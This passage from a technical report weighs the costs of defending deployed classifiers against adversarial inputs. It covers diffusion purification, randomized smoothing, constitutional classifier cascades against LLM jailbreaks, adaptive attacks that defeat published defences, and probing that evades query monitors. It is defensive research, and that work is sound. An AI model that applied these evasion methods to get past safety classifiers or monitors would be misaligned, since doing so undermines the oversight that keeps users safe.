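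Cleaning works much better when the attacker doesn't take the cleaner into account. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8 brightness levels, DiffPure kept 87–88% accuracy against attacks computed on the classifier alone and about 47% against the strongest attacks that included the cleaner. Yeh and colleagues reached 88–89% and 53%, respectively. The 47% and 53% match 30 and 34 correct answers out of 64 images, so the difference could easily be chance. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's collection average 53.4% under attack, so cleaning seems to protect about as well as typical adversarial training, though the attacks differ.

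Cleaning an image takes about 100 denoising steps, each a full pass through the diffusion model. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports processing 825 CIFAR-10 images a second on one A100 processor, with one denoising step and one classification per image. If each of the 100 steps took 1/825 of a second, cleaning would take about 0.12 seconds per image, and a service that receives 10 million images a day would need about 14 processors.

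Filters also increase the computation an attacker needs. The strongest attack on DiffPure took about an hour per image, and the same attack on the most elaborate version of Yeh and colleagues' defence took more than six hours. This might deter someone who needs thousands of altered images, but probably not someone who needs only one.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Unlike input cleaning, it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy lands in the winning class, p_B the probability for the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An attacker can't change the winner with a total change smaller than

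$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.25 and the two classes get 90% and 10% of the copies, R is 0.32.

The operator can only estimate p_A from a sample of copies. If all N copies agree, the operator can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/N), which is 93.3% for 100 copies and 99.3% for 1,000, so more copies allow a larger guarantee. The table uses Carlini and colleagues' speed, the earlier price of $2 per GPU-hour, and 10 million small images a day.

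| Copies per image | Seconds per image | Processors needed | Cost per month | Largest possible R at σ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0012 | 0.14 | $200 | none |
| 100 | 0.12 | 14 | $20,200 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 140 | $202,000 | 0.62 |

Using ten times as much computing raises the largest guaranteed radius by about two-thirds. Both radii are small compared with 1.74, the total change from altering every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness levels, the usual limit in adversarial training.

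For large photographs, Carlini and colleagues used bigger models and report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. At that rate, 100 copies would take two and a half minutes and 1,000 would take 25 minutes. If 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch, they would take about 5 and 47 seconds. Even these shorter times are far too slow for checking every image on a busy service.

An operator who only wants a decision, without a guarantee of a particular size, can use fewer copies. In the standard procedure, the system abstains when the vote is too close, and a decision layer can send those inputs for inspection. If the two leading classes share all the votes and the operator accepts a 0.1% risk of error, the winning class needs 67 of 100 votes, or 553 of 1,000. Thresholds are harder to handle. Ponte and colleagues couldn't set malware detectors of this kind to a chosen false-positive rate.

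### A trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so smoothing normally requires retraining them with noise. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead put a denoiser in front of the classifier. They first train the denoiser to restore clean images, then fine-tune it so that the classifier gives each restored image the same label as the original. The classifier's weights stay fixed. An operator who can't see inside the classifier can fine-tune the denoiser using substitute models.

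The table gives results for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly and is guaranteed to keep classifying correctly under any total change up to about 0.5. The last row comes from Carlini and colleagues, who used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser.

| Setup | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 12% | 4% |
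| Denoiser trained on substitute classifiers | 56% | 31% |
| Denoiser trained with access to the classifier | 60% | 33% |
| Classifier retrained on noisy images | 70% | 52% |
| Ready-made diffusion model and a stronger classifier | 82.8% | 71.1% |

The denoiser recovers a good part of the benefit of retraining, but not all of it. To train a denoiser for the ImageNet classifier, Salman and colleagues used four GPUs for about 51 hours, or 204 GPU-hours, and each noise level needs its own denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also notes that the operator can keep an existing classifier, but someone still has to train the denoiser.

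For their main results, Carlini and colleagues used a denoiser and a classifier that other people had already trained. The classifier alone scores 88.6% on images without noise, and smoothing lowered that clean accuracy by about six points. The good results on images may not carry over to PDFs or programs. An operator who scans those files would probably have to train a denoiser, and small random changes to bytes can break a file in a way that noise doesn't break a photograph.

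They also removed the noise in a single step, which takes far less computing than the full process. The single step was more accurate too, because repeated denoising tends to add details that weren't in the original. A newer multi-step method beat the single step by 1 to 18 points on noisy CIFAR-10 images, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy, or 3,500 times per image with 100 copies.

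Carlini and colleagues also fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images, which raised clean accuracy from 88.1% to 91.2% and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5%. For a smaller classifier, fine-tuning raised certified accuracy from 55.7% to 63.8%.

Salman and colleagues also protected four commercial image-recognition services that they could only query. They used 100 copies per image to stay within budget, and showed on one service that 1,000 copies gave better guarantees. Each copy is a paid request, so at a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand requests, each image would cost 10 cents with 100 copies and $1 with 1,000.

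### Detecting manipulated inputs

A manipulation detector is a second classifier trained to tell altered inputs from unaltered ones. The decision layer can reject or inspect the inputs the detector flags, without any change to the main model.

*Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, March 2026) compares such a detector with adversarial training. The paper comes from particle physics, where no one deliberately evades classifiers, but simulated data might differ from real data in ways that mislead them. Its attack changes individual collision records while keeping the overall distribution of each feature, and the correlations between features, nearly the same, so the usual statistical checks would miss it. The attacker knew the classifier's design and training data but not its weights.

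On Higgs boson data, the attack changed the undefended classifier's answer about 70% of the time. Adversarial training cut this to about 20% on average, or 15% with the best of ten rounds of retraining. With the detector, only 5–8% of attacks both changed the answer and went unnoticed.

The detector did better than adversarial training and did not change the classifier's accuracy. But the comparison favours the detector, because it was trained on the same kind of attack it faced in the test, and nobody tuned the attacks to evade it. It also needs attacked examples for training, so the operator avoids retraining the main model but still has to produce attacks. Every input needs an extra model call. If the detector is as large as the main model, scoring takes twice the computation, which is still much less than smoothing with 100 copies.

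False alarms are a bigger obstacle for a security service. On a related task, sorting particle jets, the detector correctly passed only around 80% of clean records at strict settings. Physicists can often discard some of their data, but at that rate an attachment service with 10 million files a day would have to inspect or block about 2 million legitimate ones. Some clean records also drew false alarms from two, three or four of ten separately trained detectors, more often than chance would explain, so a mail service might repeatedly flag the same customers' files.

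### Separate safety classifiers for language models

Developers of large language models use separate classifiers to block harmful requests and replies. Attackers try to evade these classifiers with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get answers that the model should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field, such as chemical weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the version built at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model then generates example prompts and replies for each kind, and a program varies them through translation, rewording and known attack techniques. Anthropic uses the results for adversarial training of two language models that are smaller and easier to replace than the main model.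 One checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as it appears, so it can stop a reply partway through. When the rules change, Anthropic has to retrain these classifiers but not the main model.

In automated tests on unfamiliar attacks, the guarded system refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased the computation for each reply by 23.7% and raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the rise in refusals as not statistically significant. But at 10 million exchanges a day, a rise of that size would mean 38,000 more refusals.

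People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused far more harmless requests than the later one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty, which offered rewards for breaking the system, did find one universal jailbreak.

### Sending only suspicious cases to the costly check

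A cascade reduces the computing by running a cheap check on everything and a costly one only on what the cheap check flags. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ per input, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

The first check, which uses less compute, only escalates cases rather than refusing them, so the operator can set it to flag many harmless ones. But the cascade misses any attack the first check lets through. If the first check flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%.

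Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe four successive systems at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Added computing, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
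| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of a small and a larger classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives a total of 0.43c₂, with 77% coming from the small classifier, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The fourth system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while writing its reply. They estimate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs about 377,000 operations for each word or word fragment, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on,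 the total falls to 0.055c₂, about an eighth of the previous system's. Most of that saving comes from the probe using so little compute, and the rest from passing on less traffic.

The probe leaves the main model's weights unchanged but depends on them. A new version of the model produces different internal numbers, so the developer has to train a new probe. A company that rents access to someone else's model usually can't see these numbers, so it would have to use an ordinary small classifier instead.

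Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for one of its larger models. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop came before the first of the four systems in the table. The final system's refusal rate was about a third lower than the first system's, but higher than that of either intermediate system. The 0.05% figure comes from live traffic in December 2025, when the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. At 10 million exchanges a day, it would send 550,000 to the compute-heavy check and refuse 5,000.

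The evidence on protection is weaker than the evidence on cost. With a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the first system's 0.019. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate, so some improvement is likely. The tests also used different main models and, in part, different questions and rewards, which makes the rates harder to compare.

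OpenAI also uses cascades, but with a second stage that takes more computing. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), small, fast classifiers pick out content on sensitive subjects such as biology, and a reasoning model then checks it against a written policy. Staff can change the policy without retraining anything. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts both as it learns about the risks. In some launches, this safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing. The announcement doesn't give the rate of wrong refusals.

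OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model that reasons from a policy. An operator with plenty of labels and a stable policy may therefore do better with a trained classifier. Paying for a larger reasoning model may not help much. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the open versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters both scored 82.9% on a moderation test, by a measure that combines precision and detection rate.

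Checking everything can take even more computing. Monitoring OpenAI's own models during internal work takes roughly 20% of the computing those models use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### Why extra computing works better on a hardened model

A language model can also use more computing to answer, for example by reasoning at length before it replies. OpenAI researchers had found that this made models more resistant to many text attacks but helped much less with manipulated images. In October 2025, *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues) proposed that extra computing helps a model follow its instructions, but that a model that badly misreads an attacked image can't follow them well, however long it reasons. Robust training should therefore make the extra computing more useful.

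Researchers compared three similar models that answer questions about images. In one experiment, they used projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter an image and force a wrong answer about an object. The prompt included a correct description of the object and told the model to trust the text if the image disagreed. Repeating the description required more computation. In another experiment, the models classified 200 images with and without written reasoning. Other researchers had altered these images to fool different models.

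| Robust training | PGD steps to succeed, no description | PGD steps, description given five times | Accuracy on altered images, direct answer | Accuracy on altered images, with reasoning | Accuracy on clean images, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 38.0% | 44.5% | 82.0% |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 56.0% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 | 62.0% | 73.0% | 72.5% |

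The PGD results are more convincing. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 64 brightness levels, the repeated description made it about two and a half times as long for the heavily trained model but barely slowed it for the ordinary one. At a limit of 16 levels, the repeated description also helped the lightly trained model, increasing the attack from 18.8 steps to 27.2.

The classification results show the same pattern, but less strongly. Reasoning corrected a net 13 of the 200 images for the ordinary model, 19 for the lightly trained one and 22 for the heavily trained one, and differences this small could be partly luck. Size doesn't seem to substitute for robust training, since two much larger ordinary models, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained only 5 points and half a point.

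This limits how much an operator can gain by leaving the model unchanged and using more computing for each decision. But the hardening can be fairly light. McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned only the part of a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model that processes images. Longer reasoning then improved robustness significantly, which it had not done before the fine-tuning.

Hardening still lowers accuracy on clean images, as it usually does. With reasoning, the heavily trained model is 9.5 points less accurate than the ordinary one on these images but 28.5 points more accurate on altered ones. By the break-even formula, it makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than a quarter of the images.

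## Testing a decision layer and keeping it current

DiffPure is much less effective against attackers who take it into account, and many other components that operators add around an unchanged model have the same weakness. A test therefore has to include an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. An operator who leaves this out may pay for inspections and extra processors that provide little protection.

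### The test procedure

1. State what the attacker knows and can spend. In the monthly malware study by Li and colleagues, the PGD attacker has the model's weights, while the MalGuise attacker knows only what type of features the detector uses and can ask it for scores. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) limits its claim to attackers who prepare their inputs on a different model, and calls attackers who know the defence an open challenge.
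2. Attack the whole system, including the routers, filters, thresholds and the rule that picks the action. The attacker needs only one part to fail.
3. Design at least one attack for the layer itself. Google does this for its Gemini language model so that protection doesn't depend on secrecy, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).
4. Report results at a fixed false-positive rate, along with the share of traffic held for inspection. Otherwise a layer that held every file would look perfect. Whether a file evades also depends on the threshold, so Li and colleagues ran MalGuise at each of their three false-positive rates.
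5. Compare defences on the same inputs, with the same computing budget for the attacker. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that mismatched models, unverified code and uneven budgets can produce misleading claims of robustness.
6. Run the layer silently on live traffic before it acts.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, show how much the third and fifth steps matter. They tested an AI agent that picks the product a customer asked for from a web page showing five. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product so that the agent picks it instead. The table compares ways of cleaning the page before the agent chooses.

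| Cleaning method | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the cleaning | Accuracy, attacker aware of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Four-step diffusion | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Four-step diffusion, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Each accuracy was measured on 60 pages and could be off by about 12 points. The two diffusion cleaners look equally good against the unaware attacker, and based on those results an operator would probably choose the one that loses less clean accuracy. That cleaner is 23 points less accurate than the other against the aware attacker.

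They also found a loss of accuracy that doesn't appear in tests on small images. Diffusion cleaners often shrink an image to 256 by 256 pixels. When the agent had to read text in photographs, shrinking them cut its accuracy by 35.7 points. Cleaning the photographs at full size cut accuracy by only 4.0 points, but this required a vote over 20 cleaned copies, which took about 28 seconds per photograph. With four copies, the loss was 10.8 points.

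### Why weak tests mislead

**Hidden gradients.** PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient, so a component that hides the gradient can make a system look robust even when it isn't. Calculating the exact gradient through a diffusion cleaner takes a lot of memory, so testers often use a shortcut that treats the cleaner as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the shortcut works fairly well for JPEG compression and blurring, which barely alter ordinary images, but much less well for diffusion, which alters even clean ones. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) tested DiffPure with both the shortcut and exact gradients, using a majority vote over ten cleaned copies. Accuracy under attack was 72.3% with the shortcut and 39.5% with exact gradients.

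MimicDiffusion, a newer cleaner, builds an image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its developers reported 92.7% accuracy under attack, but standard software doesn't calculate the gradient through that guide by default, so their attack had little gradient information to use. Kassis and colleagues corrected this, and accuracy fell to 25.8% when a majority vote decided the label and to 2.7% when a single error in 128 tries counted as a success for the attacker.

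**Random outputs.** If a randomized system classifies an attacked input correctly with probability p, it gets N independent tries all right with probability

$$p^N.$$

A system that is right 90% of the time is right ten times in a row only 35% of the time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to show that randomness helps attackers who can resend the same input. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also criticises tests that allow only one try. An attacker can also average over many random draws to find a change to the input that works on most of them.

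The results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 show how much the test matters:

| Test | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier published test, one try | 62.1% |
| Exact gradients, one try | 48.1% |
| Exact gradients, majority vote over 10 copies | 39.5% |
| Exact gradients, any error in 10 tries counts | 17.2% |
| Smoother changes to the image, majority vote over 128 copies | 2.7–3.1% |

The rows don't all use the same classifier. The last row also limits how different the image looks to a viewer, instead of how much each pixel changes.

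Randomized inspection has the same weakness. In the three-template example, a file that uses template A escapes inspection 35% of the time. If the system makes a new random draw for each copy, an attacker who sends three copies gets at least one past inspection 72% of the time.

Lucas and colleagues recommend removing randomness by reusing the same noise for every input. This made almost no difference to randomized smoothing with five or more copies, but DiffPure's accuracy under their attack fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it only to 83%. Fixed noise makes a defence easier to test, but an operator should measure how much it weakens the defence.

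**Attacks tuned to the old system.** Lin and colleagues compressed photographs at JPEG quality 20 and attacked them with changes designed to survive milder compression, at qualities of 60 to 95. The agent was 66.9% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 57.1% when they added one attack designed for qualities of 10 to 95.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) tests a layer that leaves the model unchanged and alters its scores to mislead attackers who query it. Two simple adaptive attacks cut accuracy from 81.4% to as low as 57.3%. With a revised layer, accuracy stayed at about 76%, but the test used the attacks devised for the first version. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack on a modified defence has to use knowledge of the new version. An operator who re-optimises inspection probabilities every month therefore needs a new test every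 month. Constraint generation includes a search for each attacker's best response, which can serve as a first check, but it covers only the attackers the operator has modelled.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that an adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defence. If it doesn't, the attack is probably badly designed. Lin and colleagues also check whether the attack keeps improving when run for three times as long, and that accuracy doesn't rise when the attacker may make larger changes.

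### How defences fared when researchers tested them again

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises three earlier rounds of testing. Adaptive attacks evaded all ten detection methods in the first round, seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference in the second, and all thirteen defences in the third.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, the most relevant study for a decision layer, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine defences that clean each input or adjust the model while it runs. All nine did worse than their developers had reported, by 5 to 52 points, and made decisions 2 to 518 times slower. Four weakened the model they were protecting. One made decisions 46 times slower and lowered accuracy under attack from 63.0% to 61.0%.

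Defences for language models have had similar results. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

These counts probably overstate the risk to an ordinary service, because many of the tests gave the attacker full access to the model and the defence, which few real attackers have. But the drops were so large that a developer's own figure is a poor basis for a budget unless it comes from an adaptive test.

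### Measuring what an attack costs

A success rate counts an attack that works on the first try the same as one that needs ten. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead measure how much computing it takes to make a language model answer harmful requests. Let R(λ) be the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within λ tries, and C(λ) the average number of operations spent per request by then. Plotting R against C gives a risk-compute curve. The computing needed for a 50% success rate is

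$$C_{50}=\min_{\lambda}\{\,C(\lambda): R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\,\}.$$

The table compares an attack that uses gradients with one that inserts the request into ready-made templates. Each attack gets up to ten tries, and compute is measured in trillions of operations.

| Model | Gradient attack, success | Gradient attack, C₅₀ | Template attack, success | Template attack, C₅₀ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
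| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36% | never reached | 86% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 67% | 189.0 | 83% | 24.5 |

The gradient attack takes 20 times the resources against the larger Qwen2.5 model, but the template attack takes only 2.8 times, and an attacker can choose the template attack. The extra safety training made the template attack slightly harder but the gradient attack much easier. An operator should therefore plan for the working attack that takes the fewest resources, not the average one.

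All these attacks are cheap enough that the computing cost would deter almost nobody. The gradient attack took 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, or 3 to 10 cents per request at $2 per GPU-hour. However, the models are small, and attacks designed for a particular defence, which Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test, might succeed with less computing.

For a deployed service, getting caught may cost the attacker more than computing does. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the attacker's cost as

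$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ the cost of each, Q_flagged the number that the classifier flags, and c_flagged the extra cost of a flag, such as a suspended account. In their tests on photographs, the classifier flagged 50–84% of the queries from existing attacks. The most economical attack needed 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. If a query costs the attacker a tenth of a cent and a flag costs 50 cents (both made-up prices), the attack costs about $122, nearly all of it from flags.

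Attackers can adapt to this too. Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries. Their most discreet attack of one type needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries, which is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. They recommend reporting both counts so that each operator can apply its own prices. *ATAC* (2025), which tests a correction method for image classifiers, similarly reports the attack's running time alongside the remaining accuracy. An operator can raise the cost of a flagged query (c_flagged) without changing the model, by suspending accounts or charging for new ones.

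### Running the layer silently

In a silent run, the new layer receives real scores and records its decisions, but only the old rule's decisions take effect. This tests the operator's assumptions about ordinary traffic. In the three-template example, the new layer should select about 15,000 of the day's 100,000 files. If it selects 18,000 a day for several days, the assumed template shares are wrong and the operator must solve for the probabilities again. Analysts can also check a random sample of the files on which the new layer and the old rule disagree.

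A silent run can't show how attackers will respond to the new rule, because they still face the old one. The operator will see their response only after release.

### Faults that appear after release

A classifier's scores can stop matching real probabilities. If the layer treats a score of 0.55 as a 55% chance that a file is malicious, analysts should confirm about 110 of 200 randomly chosen files with that score as malicious, give or take 7 by chance. If they confirm only 70, the operator can map 0.55 to a probability of 35% and re-optimise the layer. This is enough as long as malicious files still tend to score higher than legitimate ones. If the two groups' scores increasingly overlap, the model needs retraining.

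The sample has to represent all traffic, not just inspected files. Under a randomized rule, the operator can correct for uneven inspection by weighting each inspected file by one over its inspection probability, so a template-B file inspected with probability 0.42 counts as about 2.4 files. The operator also needs to audit a small random sample of the files that the rule never inspects.

**Attackers' preferences may change.** The usual sign is that malicious files, including those found in random audits, start using different templates. Suppose template C becomes worth 8 to attackers instead of 3. The best new rule inspects A a third of the time, C a sixth of the time and B never, which lowers their gain from 8 to 6.67. Re-optimising helps only a little because C makes up 70% of traffic. To do much better, the operator needs more inspection capacity or a model that can tell malicious C files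 from legitimate ones, which may mean retraining.

Attackers can use up inspection capacity by sending harmless files that look suspicious. The review queue then grows while the share of files confirmed as malicious falls. The extra files often come from a few senders or from many new ones. If attackers sent 20,000 harmless template-A files a day, the rule would select about 13,000 more files than the service can inspect. If the service then skipped files at random, the attackers' best gain would rise from 3.46 to about 6.5.

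Limiting inspections per sender, and holding excess files instead of delivering them, is a better remedy than retraining. Retraining could even make the problem worse, because thousands of suspicious-looking files labeled "legitimate" could cause the next model to miss malicious files that look the same. The operator should therefore limit the weight of those suspicious-looking files in the training data.

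Many near-copies of one file, some flagged and some delivered, suggest that someone is probing the classifier for a version that gets through. Monitors that look for similar queries can help, but *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that legitimate queries can also look alike and that attackers can adjust their changes to stay below the similarity limit. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found four such monitors highly vulnerable to adaptive attackers. In *MalProtect* (2023), probing evaded malware detectors protected by earlier monitors more than 60% of the time in most cases, and evaded those protected by the paper's own monitor at most about 18% of the time.

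The operator can suspend accounts or give near-copies the same decision by changing only the decision layer. If the attacker has already found malicious files that score as low as ordinary ones, the operator can block those files by signature for a while, but the model needs retraining or better features.

### The cost of upkeep

Published evidence is better on the computing cost of testing than on the cost of staff time. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion cleaner ran for two days on two A100 processors, or 96 GPU-hours, and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. The table uses 96 GPU-hours for a monthly test, with made-up amounts of staff time and the same prices as before.

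| Monthly task | Work | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive test of the changed layer | 96 GPU-hours and 40 staff hours | $4,192 |
| Checking probabilities in five score ranges | 1,000 files examined by analysts | $5,000 |
| Re-optimising the rule and reviewing a silent run | 10 staff hours | $1,000 |
| Watching for probing and queue flooding | 15 analyst hours | $900 |
| Total | | $11,092 |

Computing makes up less than 2% of the total. If the service already labels a random sample of files each month to keep up with concept drift, it can use the same labels to check its probabilities and save part of the $5,000.

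AI agents may reduce the staff time needed for adaptive tests. In March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues reported in *AutoAdvExBench* that their agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents had devised attack methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The targets included OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. *Claudini* proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for any defence. Attackers can use the same agents, so operators may have to test more often.

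Slow layers take much longer to test. Lin and colleagues' attack on the shopping agent needed about 14,400 runs of the cleaner for each version they tested on all 60 pages. At 1.05 seconds per run, that takes about 4 hours. The original 200-step cleaner takes 45.6 seconds per run, so the same number of runs would take 182 hours, not counting gradient calculations. Lin and colleagues ran the adaptive attack on the four-step version but not on the 200-step one.

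## Comparing the cost of retraining and of a decision layer

Most of the bill for adversarial training arrives with each update, while a decision layer costs a little on every input. An operator can compare the two by putting them into the same yearly total:

$$C = U\,(T+A+L+R) \;+\; N\,(e\,k+i) \;+\; M\,s\,h$$

U is the number of updates a year, and T, A, L and R are the costs per update of training, producing attacks, labels and release work. N is the number of inputs a year, e is the share of them on which the defence causes an extra error, k is the cost of each such error, and i is the cost of extra computing per input. M is the number of malicious inputs that attackers alter in a year, s is the share of those that still get through, and h is the average loss from each one that gets through.

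The comparison should include only the costs that the defence adds, so a service that already labels files and releases a new model every month can leave out L and most of R. PGD generates its attacks during training, so an operator who also enters their cost under A counts it twice.

Every price and volume below is an assumption unless a source is named.

### A small malware detector

Suppose a service scans 10 million files a day, or 3.65 billion a year, of which 1% are malicious, and updates its detector every month. In the monthly malware study, each update took 18.40 hours with the slowest defence, including the time to produce the attacks, and 0.24 hours with no defence. At $1 per machine-hour, a year of updates would cost $221 with that defence and $3 without it.

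The $1 hourly rate is on the high side for the graphics card alone. Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPUs from $0.5/hr* lists the card that Li and colleagues used at $0.50 an hour, or $0.22 on its "community" machines. But producing the attacks used 30 parallel workers. If each needed its own machine at $1 an hour, the bill would be about $6,500 a year.

If the hardened model raises one extra false alarm per 10,000 files, and each costs $1 to check, the extra false alarms cost $365,000 a year. The earlier estimate for the same increase was $1.8 million because it was based on five-minute checks, whereas $1 pays for one minute of an analyst's time.

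Assume that the decision layer adds $0.00001 of computing per file, or $36,500 a year, and sends analysts 200 more files a day, at $1 each. Testing and maintaining the layer costs an estimated $11,092 a month, including $4,192 for an adaptive test that a hardened model also needs.

| Yearly cost added | Small detector, hardened | Large model, hardened | Decision layer, either case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
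| Training and attack production | $200 | $36,000,000 | – |
| Adaptive tests | $50,300 | $50,300 | $50,300 |
| False alarms or extra reviews | $365,000 | $365,000 | $73,000 |
| Extra computing per file | – | – | $36,500 |
| Re-optimising, checking scores and monitoring | – | – | $82,800 |
| Total before losses from evasion | $415,500 | $36,415,300 | $242,600 |

For the small detector, the decision layer costs about $173,000 a year less than hardening. False alarms make up 88% of the cost of hardening, and staff time makes up most of the cost of the layer. The table leaves out the initial engineering, which is writing the layer itself or, for hardening, writing an attack that produces working files. At $100 an hour, 500 hours of this work would add $50,000 to either plan in the first year.

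The cost of the decision layer depends on how much inspection it requires. At $1 per machine-hour, the assumed price of $0.00001 per file pays for 0.036 seconds of computing. Ponte and colleagues needed about 8.1 seconds to run a Windows program in an emulator and record its behaviour, so the assumed price would pay for emulating one file in 225. A randomized rule that sent 15% of traffic to such an emulator would cost $1.2 million a year, about three times as much as hardening the model.

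Sending fewer files to emulation saves money but can also weaken the defence. In tests, a pipeline that emulated nearly every legitimate file took at least 4 seconds per file on average. Adding two score thresholds, so that only uncertain files went to the emulator, made most versions about ten times faster. For 10 million files a day, that would save roughly $3.7 million a year. But the slow pipeline resisted attacks best overall, because the filtered versions did not emulate malicious files that scored low enough at the middle stage. Attacks also slowed the pipelines by making files larger and pushing more of them to emulation, so the layer's computing bill is likely to rise when attackers are active.

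### A large model

Suppose that one ordinary training run costs $1 million. By the K+1 rule, training with three attack steps costs $4 million, which adds $3 million per update, or $36 million over 12 updates. (The 12 ordinary runs cost $12 million under either plan.) The extra training makes up 99% of the cost of hardening. The false alarms that dominated the small case still cost $365,000.

Rental prices can change this cost by a factor of three. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an average of $2.74 per GPU-hour for completed rentals of Nvidia's H100 in mid-October, and a median advertised rate of $3.53. A budget of $1 million buys about 365,000 GPU-hours at the lower price and 283,000 at the higher.

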